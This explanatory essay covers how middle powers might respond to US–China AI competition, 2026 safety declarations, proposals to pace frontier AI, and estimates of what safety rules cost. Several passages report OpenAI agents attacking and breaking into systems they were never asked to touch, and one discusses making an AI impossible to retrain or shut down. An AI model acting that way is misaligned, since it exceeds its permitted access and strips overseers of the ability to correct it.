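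The political scientist Guilherme Schneider fears that these and many middle-income countries will get stuck in the least valuable parts of the industry. They might label data for low wages, host data centres they don't control, or import applications that drive local companies out of business. In Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, he imagines a Latin American government that accepts generous credit from a Chinese or Western consortium for AI cameras and predictive policing software. Citizens later ask about false matches and discrimination, but the supplier says the code is a trade secret. By then the police rely on the system, and the country could lose its financing and technical support if it challenges the supplier.

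Schneider argues from invented examples, without data, so the essay cannot show how common such deals are. But the mechanism is believable, because changing suppliers becomes harder once a city has built its records and training around one system. The same could happen with software that runs a power grid or a port. A diplomatic dispute could then interrupt updates to services people need every day.

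Income is only a rough guide to influence. India is much poorer per person than Italy, but it hosted this year's AI summit, was among the countries that got access to Mythos Preview, and spoke for itself at the G7. Schneider suggests that Brazil could also use its diplomatic influence, particularly in agriculture and climate policy. A small, poor country has few such options. Criminals could still use a new model to attack its hospitals, and its government might be among the last to get a model good enough to defend them.

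### Where the bystander claim is right

Other countries are largely bystanders in frontier training. Segal's count of notable models put Europe far behind the United States, and money alone would not close the gap quickly, because a new competitor would also need chips, electricity, experienced researchers and a market for its models. CFR adds that decades of American technological dominance have left other countries tied to American systems. The United Arab Emirates had plenty of money and energy but still had to negotiate for American chips.

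Other countries also have little control over the decisions that most directly affect the safety of frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI decide when to begin a training run and how long to test each model, and the American government can restrict a model's release. Dutch or Japanese officials can protest these decisions but have no formal role in making them.

The claim is much weaker if it means that other countries cannot affect how fast the frontier advances. The next generation of American chips depends on TSMC's factories, Korean memory and Japanese photoresist. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have little wish to cut off an ally, but they have the power to do so. A war over Taiwan could also stop much of the supply, even if Taiwan's government never chose to use it as leverage.

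If the United States and China both stopped training more powerful models, no other country could soon take their place at the frontier. But a company might move its training abroad to avoid the limits, as some Chinese developers already do to get around chip controls. Countries that host large data centres or supply the chips would then have to enforce the limits too.

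## What countries outside the two powers can do

Governments outside the United States and China have to choose an AI strategy before they know how the technology will develop. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed a framework for middle powers, meaning other countries with economic, technical or diplomatic weight. They argue that the best strategy depends mainly on how fast frontier AI improves and on the gap between the best systems and cheaper ones, called the frontier premium.

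### Four possible worlds

The two variables combine into four worlds:

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| **Slow progress** | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. More compute improves models dramatically, and developers learn to block distillation and protect their research. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so Chinese models fall further behind. The US government then has the means and a motive to keep the best systems at home, especially those with strong hacking or military abilities. The United States gains most, followed by any country whose products it cannot do without. The best strategy for other countries is to become one of those suppliers, or to find another way to make cutting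 them off harmful to the United States.

In Transform or Die, AI improves just as quickly, but everyone can soon get a model nearly as good as the best one. Access then matters less than how fast a country's companies, hospitals and public offices can change the way they work. A manufacturer that takes five years to adopt a new system may lose its customers to a foreign rival using the same system. Criminals can get these models too, so spending on cyber defence becomes urgent.

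Under Tiered Access, the best models stay well ahead but improve slowly, which gives Washington time to sort countries into groups and offer each group different terms, as the Biden administration did with chips. Close allies do best, and a government's priority is to secure a long contract that guarantees its place in the top group. The slow pace would also give a coalition that wanted its own model its best chance of catching up.

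In Adopt for Advantage, AI becomes a more ordinary technology that most countries can afford. The European think tank CFG describes a similar scenario, "The Plateau", in which small, cheap models run locally and serve particular languages and communities. Countries gain by using AI in industries where they are already strong. Building an expensive national model would probably be a waste of money.

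The present has features of more than one of these worlds. Progress is fast, and the best open-weight model trails the frontier by only about three months on general tests, which resembles Transform or Die. But in cybersecurity the gap is about six months, and the US government has already cut off foreigners' access to two models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see that cutoff as the beginning of the restrictions they expect in Chokepoint World.

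The two variables also affect each other. A three-month delay leaves a model with about 71% of the leader's ability if abilities double every six months, but only 50% if they double every three. Faster progress could therefore put a country in Chokepoint World even if the follower's delay stays the same.

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for leverage in the supply chain, because it is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the futures most dangerous to them. Their example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. The example is encouraging, but a country starting today might not have a comparable industry until the 2040s or later, so the advice is much more useful to governments that already have a strong supplier and must decide whether to protect it.

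### National and pooled models

Canada, for example, is backing a national developer, Cohere. Josh Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, calls Cohere the "Canadian champion" and links to news that Canada will invest up to $1.6 billion in it. Even if those are American dollars, that is about 1% of the average planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The investment could give Canada a useful model for government offices and businesses that don't want to depend on an American company, but it will not put Canada at the frontier.

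A group of countries could afford much more. Reed summarises a proposal by Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht for allied democracies to build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly three-quarters of the average planned spending of the same four American companies. Ten countries sharing the cost equally would each pay $12.5 billion a year.

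Leicht wants the project to work like a frontier company, with highly paid engineers, enormous compute and very little political interference. Each country would appoint one person to deal with the project. He doesn't expect it to make a profit, and compares it to a warplane, which a government buys because it wants to have one.

The project's cost may be easier to manage than the American reaction. The US could impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence, block sales of Nvidia chips or restrict the AI coding agents that the project's engineers would need. Leicht thinks the coalition would have to threaten to withhold its chipmaking equipment in return. The plan therefore works best for countries that already control a chokepoint, and they would use up some of that leverage before the first model is built.

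Prominent researchers support the idea. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and others published a blueprint for "mid-sized economies" to develop advanced AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes the blueprint's warning that countries without their own models or the hardware to train them will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". The warning leaves out countries that depend on American models but supply something valuable in return.

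A joint project could also concentrate on safety. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) suggests copying CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of equipment that none would build alone. Middle powers would pool money and infrastructure and agree on common oversight of high-risk AI. Such a laboratory could test other developers' models without training competing ones, if the developers gave it access.

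### Chokepoints and small coalitions

Building a chokepoint is harder than joining a supply chain. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) reports that Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Success would bring jobs and experience, but an 8% share would give Vietnam little power over customers, who could turn to suppliers elsewhere.

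Some countries also have leverage over China. Liu estimates that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, although China is the largest producer of the raw material. Germany and South Korea could therefore pressure China as well as the US, which matters if they want a limit on AI that applies to both.

Liu considers complete self-reliance in AI an illusion and recommends small coalitions of states that trust each other. Her example is a supply chain for photonics, the technology that uses light to carry data, in advanced AI chips. France's Soitec, Israel's Tower Semiconductor, America's Lumentum and Sweden's Sivers each specialise in a different part of the chain. When partners need each other like this, none can easily exploit its position.

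A coalition also makes threats more believable. If the Netherlands alone stopped servicing chipmaking machines, Washington could concentrate its retaliation on one small country. A joint demand with Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories rely on those machines, would be harder to punish. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice.

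Keeping the coalition together would be difficult. Washington could offer one member better access, military help or a tariff exemption to leave. Taiwan, which needs American weapons most, would find such an offer hard to refuse. The coalition might withstand this pressure better if it demanded fair treatment in the next model release than if it tried to stop American development altogether.

### Fast adoption

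Most countries control no chokepoint in the AI supply chain and cannot afford to build a frontier model. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Their warning against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives" is in tension with Leicht's case for a joint frontier project.

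Adopting AI costs less than building a model, but it can move income abroad. Suppose a British company replaces staff who earned £5 million a year with an American AI service costing £1 million. The company saves £4 million, while £1 million leaves the country and the government loses the income tax on £5 million of wages. Taxes on the company's higher profits may replace only part of that loss. Leicht and Ball list this shift of income, from wages to capital and from other economies to the countries that build AI, among the problems governments have yet to solve.

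The London think tank Chatham House points out that a country relying on one superpower can get the most advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. But the country then has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept rules that conflict with what its own people want.

In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks the idea that Europe should offer American companies building permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks for data centres in exchange for access to their models. She expects such deals to lead to further capture by those companies. Her objection is strongest if the contract still allows Washington to cut off access. The host country would have some control over a data centre's building and electricity, but very little over a model whose owner can withhold the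 next version.

The United States has its own reasons to offer good terms. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, American leadership creates a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads. Countries that are still choosing a supplier may therefore get better terms now than after their hospitals and tax offices depend on that supplier.

### Forethought's two-stage plan

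The research organisation Forethought has published a more ambitious plan for Britain, other European democracies, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The plan assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could eventually produce up to 99% of the world's economic output. It still treats the contest with China as uncertain enough for the United States to need its allies.

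In the first stage, middle powers try to keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI advances. They demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. To make these demands harder to refuse, they host secure data centres, use a lot of frontier AI, buy large stakes in the companies that make it and support American foreign policy. They also build the factories, robots, batteries and power supplies that a superintelligence would need to produce anything.

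Access to AI alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value when people combine it with factories, expertise, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 20% of the economic gains and 70% of the rest went to people and businesses abroad, other countries would receive 56% of the total. These numbers are invented, and the author describes a favourable split as a hope. If robots built by a few companies replaced most of those factories and experts, other countries' share would be much smaller.

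The United States might stop honouring a deal to exchange chips for access once superintelligence made its allies unnecessary. One proposal, credited to the AI Futures Project, is that allies could eventually demand kill switches for American data centres, which would let them destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew access. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this, and a hacker or a false alarm might also trigger the switch.

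The second stage is a backup in case the United States is about to dominate everyone else. Middle powers would first ask for a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. Americans could use it to become far richer than everyone else, but not to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty.

The United States might accept because it would give up little that it wants and get continued cooperation in return. But the promise would be binding only if no future president could retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with an obedient one. This would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which could seem insane to Americans. If developers had misjudged the AI's goals, nobody could correct the mistake.

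Checking the promise would be just as hard. Inspectors can examine how a company trained a model, but they would also have to show that no group of people and other AIs could ever overpower the model. The author compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war.

Smaller demands look more realistic. The plan calls for middle powers to press for openness about the rules governing AI used by the American government, and for military AI designed to obey international law. They should start now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

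### The threat to turn to China

Forethought's plan depends on middle powers having an alternative to begging Washington for access to frontier AI, and the author sees China as the only one. If the United States refused to share frontier AI and China offered to, middle powers would be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The author concedes that this is far outside what politicians currently consider acceptable.

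A country's threat to switch to China's side if it loses American AI works only if Washington believes it. Suppose the country values access to Chinese AI at 40 and has already lost American AI. If it would lose trade and military protection worth 60 by switching, it would end up 20 worse off than if it did nothing, and Washington could safely ignore the threat. If those losses were worth only 20, the threat would be believable. For Taiwan, which could lose its American weapons, the losses could hardly be greater. Japan and South Korea would also be risking their main military alliance.

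China may not have enough to offer, either. Its best open-weight models are already available to anyone, so a deal would have to include something better, such as early access, private models or a lot of compute. In Chokepoint World, where middle powers would most need an alternative, Chinese models would be furthest behind. Supplying China with advanced machines and chips could narrow that gap, but it would probably take several years. Beijing could also cut off its new partners later, as Washington had.

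Capri expects long-standing alliances and deep mistrust of Beijing to push middle powers towards Silicon Valley first, although he also wants them to cooperate with China on safety. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a superpower that expects AI to decide a war will guard its systems closely from third countries to limit what its rival can learn. An ally that has just threatened to help China is an obvious country to exclude, so the threat might provoke the exclusion it is meant to prevent.

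The threat could also make AI more dangerous if it succeeded. China would gain the chips it lacks, which would narrow the gap between the two leading countries. In the basic race model, a close contest between rivals who dislike each other is the worst case for safety. One more modest alternative is to use Chinese open-weight models for ordinary work and keep buying American ones for cybersecurity. This would give governments less leverage but would avoid arming either side.

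### The diplomatic attempts of 2026

Middle powers have also tried to influence AI through summits and declarations. On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen without them, and Gideon Rachman writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that the three leaders agreed on nothing of significance. The wider efforts have brought in many more countries but not much more commitment:

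| Attempt | Who joined | What binds them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit, February | Leaders of India, France, Brazil and others | No limit on frontier models | Rules for training or release |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Nine governments and about ten companies | Voluntary promises | The US, China, Google, Meta, deadlines and penalties |
| UN call, November 23 | Nobody has signed anything yet | Nothing yet | An agreed text and support from the leading powers |
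| Manchester Compact, November 30 | Britain, which proposed it | Nothing yet | Signatories and detailed standards |

The New Delhi summit shows that many governments want a say in AI, but it has had little visible effect on later safety agreements. The Paris Call lists five earlier efforts that it builds on, including the G7 meeting in Évian and a UN Security Council meeting in September, but not the New Delhi summit.

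The Paris Call contains the most detailed promises. President Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, where France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Participating companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also names four research and civil society groups, including SaferAI, which scored the companies' safety frameworks.

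Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They also promised to build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. This goes further than a promise about public releases, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has seen it. But the declaration does not specify when a company must shut a model down, so a company could keep its promise without ever stopping a training run.

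Governments and companies also agreed to work on common tests, share non-sensitive results and warn each other about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. If these measures worked, a company would find it harder to hide a dangerous model from its rivals and regulators. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

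At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested that they begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

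UN Secretary-General António Guterres can draw on two UN bodies that include poorer countries. Every country can speak in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and an independent scientific panel provides them all with the same evidence. Neither body can order a company to stop training AI models, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

Besides calling for restraint, participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of compute, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools would help local researchers and businesses but would be far too small to produce another frontier developer.

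Britain has an advantage because in 2027 it will chair the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami and is offering its expertise to other countries.

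The institute has given Burnham a strong reason to hurry. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. He accepts that the world cannot wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. If AI's measured abilities doubled every six months, they would quadruple by then.

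Britain could act sooner at home, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. But the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law could not control Google's work in California, and Google might move some research there. Still, the law would place legal duties on a leading laboratory, whereas the Paris Call is voluntary and Google has not signed it.

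### Slowing the race, joining it or buying access

Most of these strategies aim to secure access to AI. Fast adoption and long contracts with American companies do not slow frontier development, and they add to the revenue that pays for new data centres. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea used their leverage over chips to get the best American models, by promising to keep supplying the United States, they would give up their strongest means of slowing American development.

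National developers such as Cohere add competitors, but most are well behind the leaders. A $500 billion joint project could catch up, and in Gan's model, a fourth racing company makes a catastrophe more likely. A publicly funded developer might care less about profit and be more willing to accept limits, but its member governments would be under pressure to show results after spending so much to catch up.

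Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, that a coalition could make the leaders hurry without catching up to them. If it stayed four months behind the Americans and published its models, American companies would have only four months to sell each advance before a free version undercut them. The US government would have the same four months to prepare its defences before terrorists and hostile states could use the advance.

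A Forethought author hopes that stronger middle powers could press the United States and China to slow down. The author also warns that a larger number of powerful states could intensify competition and make war more likely, and that alerting governments to superintelligence might bring it sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on what those governments ask for once they understand the stakes, and so far they have mostly asked to be included.

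Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could demand safety conditions, such as outside inspections of large training runs, prompt reports of accidents or an agreed limit on training, and apply the same terms to American and Chinese customers. Shared testing would also help, because a pause is easier to keep when each side can quickly see whether the other has broken it. The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact could supply some of the tests and reporting rules, but no supplier government has yet made its exports depend on them.

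## How the race argument met the calls to slow down in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the most prominent calls to slow frontier AI came from people at the American companies that build it. They all had to answer the objection that China would keep going.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,300. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

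The signers accepted much of the race argument. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They concluded that rivals need a way to slow down together, while opponents of regulation conclude from the same pressure that American companies must keep going.

Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. This is useful in a stag hunt, where a company that would like to slow down may keep racing only because it doubts that its rivals would slow down too. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts also posted messages of support, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress. But signing a statement requires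 very little, so OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence that a company will slow down.

Some people in the debate doubted that the United States needed China's agreement. The essay *America First* points out that the case for global coordination assumes China might otherwise overtake the United States. It describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model, which would allow it to set the pace alone. A unilateral slowdown would work best if Chinese developers depend on American chips and on distilling American models, because they would then slow down too. It would work less well if they do a lot of original research, and a rival three months behind could soon catch up.

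The AI Futures Project also considers domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. It defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level within a given jurisdiction, which could be one country or the whole world. In the group's policy scenario, *AI 2040*, an international agreement comes before serious American regulation, but the post suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better.

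### Amodei's three steps

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 170 million views when Mok (2026) published *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

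His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
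3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. A slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the problems of stronger models from the weak ones they had then.

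Only the third step needs China's cooperation, and Amodei says the steps do not have to happen strictly in order. He can therefore answer the objection about China without assuming that Beijing will agree to anything. American companies could start by opening themselves to evaluators, then slow down together while they are still ahead.

Critics questioned why Amodei gave the lead so much importance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of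 State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of pushing for an AI Cold War, and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

### Xi's visit and the hotline

Later in September, Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed.

The hotline could reduce the danger Xiao warned about, that one country might mistake an AI accident for an attack. But governments use a hotline after something has gone wrong. It doesn't limit what companies train or require either country to show the other its unreleased models.

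The visit shows that Beijing is willing to discuss at least one AI risk with Washington. It is weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown, because a hotline does not slow either country's progress. The November meeting in Shenzhen added nothing significant.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

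1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

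The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Stelling and colleagues had found that the gap between best and typical practice was largest in governance, so the second and fourth layers could make a real difference if the companies follow through.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a company could pass every audit and still train its next model as quickly as its chips allowed. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

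The signers and their allies disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal warnings several months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. If so, people at OpenAI saw the danger but could not make executives respond. The board committee is meant to help with this, but nobody outside the company can force it to act.

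### The proposals of November

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The law would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

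Amodei still opposed a pause, but he rejected the idea that competition with China rules out any delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei argues the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which would tighten control over chips or the equipment used to make them.

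In effect, he wants to widen the American lead with export controls and use part of it for safety. This answers people who fear that any delay would let China win, but it is less reassuring to Beijing.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting rules their rivals will find harder to follow. Anthropic has something to gain, because it already uses embedded evaluators and a law requiring them would create more new work for its competitors. Stricter chip controls would also hold back its Chinese rivals.

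Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. The charge also has little bearing on whether a 90-day wait would make AI safer.

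Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of Amodei's motives, but he thinks the government should enforce rules the industry did not design instead of letting companies set their own pace. Sacks has praised voluntary self-regulation, which leaves even more of the decision to the companies.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

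OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better.

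Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a perplexity limit to push companies to use more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could use it to make its model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. Still, it is encouraging that two close rivals were comparing measurements within a week of the proposal.

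### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before members of Congress on December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
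- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

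The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pacing law, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI's measured abilities doubled every six months, they would be eight times as high by then. Requiring approval before release would also do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research.

None of the bills is law. If Congress passed one, it would bind companies under American jurisdiction but not a lab in Beijing, so its supporters would have to show that the United States could bear the resulting disadvantage.

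### What safety rules would cost the American lead

The writer Scott Alexander (2025) tried to estimate this cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepted for the sake of argument that the United States is in a race with China and should win it.

He started from an American lead of 10 to 1 in total compute, which he considered worth one to two years of progress. He then looked at the requirements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Companies would have to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

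The tests are the easiest part to price. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a large company might spend $25 million on similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1%.

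He added another 1% for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, external safety audits and technology for checking the location of chips. A total cost of 2% would cut the American lead from 10 to about 9.8.

The effect in time is even easier to grasp. If a tenfold lead in compute is worth one to two years, and each equal percentage change in compute is worth the same amount of time, different costs would reduce the lead as follows:

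| Added cost of training | Compute lead that remains | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| 20% | 8.3 to 1 | 1 to 2 months |
| 100% | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |

A smaller starting lead barely changes the percentage lost. The American advantage was about 5 to 1 in May 2025 by Segal's figures, and a 2% cost would reduce it to 4.9 to 1. The estimate depends much more on the cost assigned to each rule.

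OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that serious precautions can require far more extra compute than the 2% Alexander estimated for all the rules he considered. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds roughly 20% to a model's compute. No law required this monitoring, and it may come to need less compute. But a law that made all American companies do the same would belong in the third row of the table, not the second.

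Delay could also matter more than money. A company can run extra tests with a small share of its compute, but it cannot recover time lost before a release. A mandatory test that held up each model by 30 days would use almost a third of a 93-day lead, which was Raschka's estimate for the best open-weight model in December. Alexander's 1% is supposed to include delay, but it comes from informal conversations with people in the industry, and it would be too low if safety reviews held up many other teams.

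Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that lawmakers pass ten such rules. He accepts that the combined cost could then decide a close race, but says chip exports would still matter more. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would drop to about 2.

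Someone's position on chip export controls is a good test of whether they oppose safety rules mainly because they are worried about China. Sacks opposed such rules partly because they might help China, but he also wanted to loosen chip controls. He could defend both positions if he thought selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, but they are hard to defend together for anyone who wants the largest possible lead in compute.

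Some safety rules might even increase the lead. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased models, and better security against a rogue AI also makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model. Chip tags that let officials monitor a future pause would help them catch smugglers in the meantime. Alexander also argues that light rules could prevent a small disaster that might frighten the government into imposing much heavier rules.

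### What a real slowdown would cost

Alexander's estimate covers rules that let companies continue at almost full speed, so it does not show that the United States could slow down without giving up much. Opponents sometimes treat a requirement to publish a safety policy as if it were a pause, and a supporter of pacing might cite the 2% figure for a much more expensive measure.

As a rough example, suppose American companies build a new generation of models every 180 days, and a mandatory wait adds 90 days to each. After 540 days they would have built two generations instead of three, leaving them 180 days behind where they could have been. That is about twice Raschka's 93-day gap, and at least 29 times the loss from a 2% rise in training costs.

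The example probably exaggerates the effect of Amodei's proposal. He would apply the wait only to much stronger models, and their developers could keep working on other things. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American models to distil. The real American lead may also be longer than public tests show, because they leave out unreleased models.

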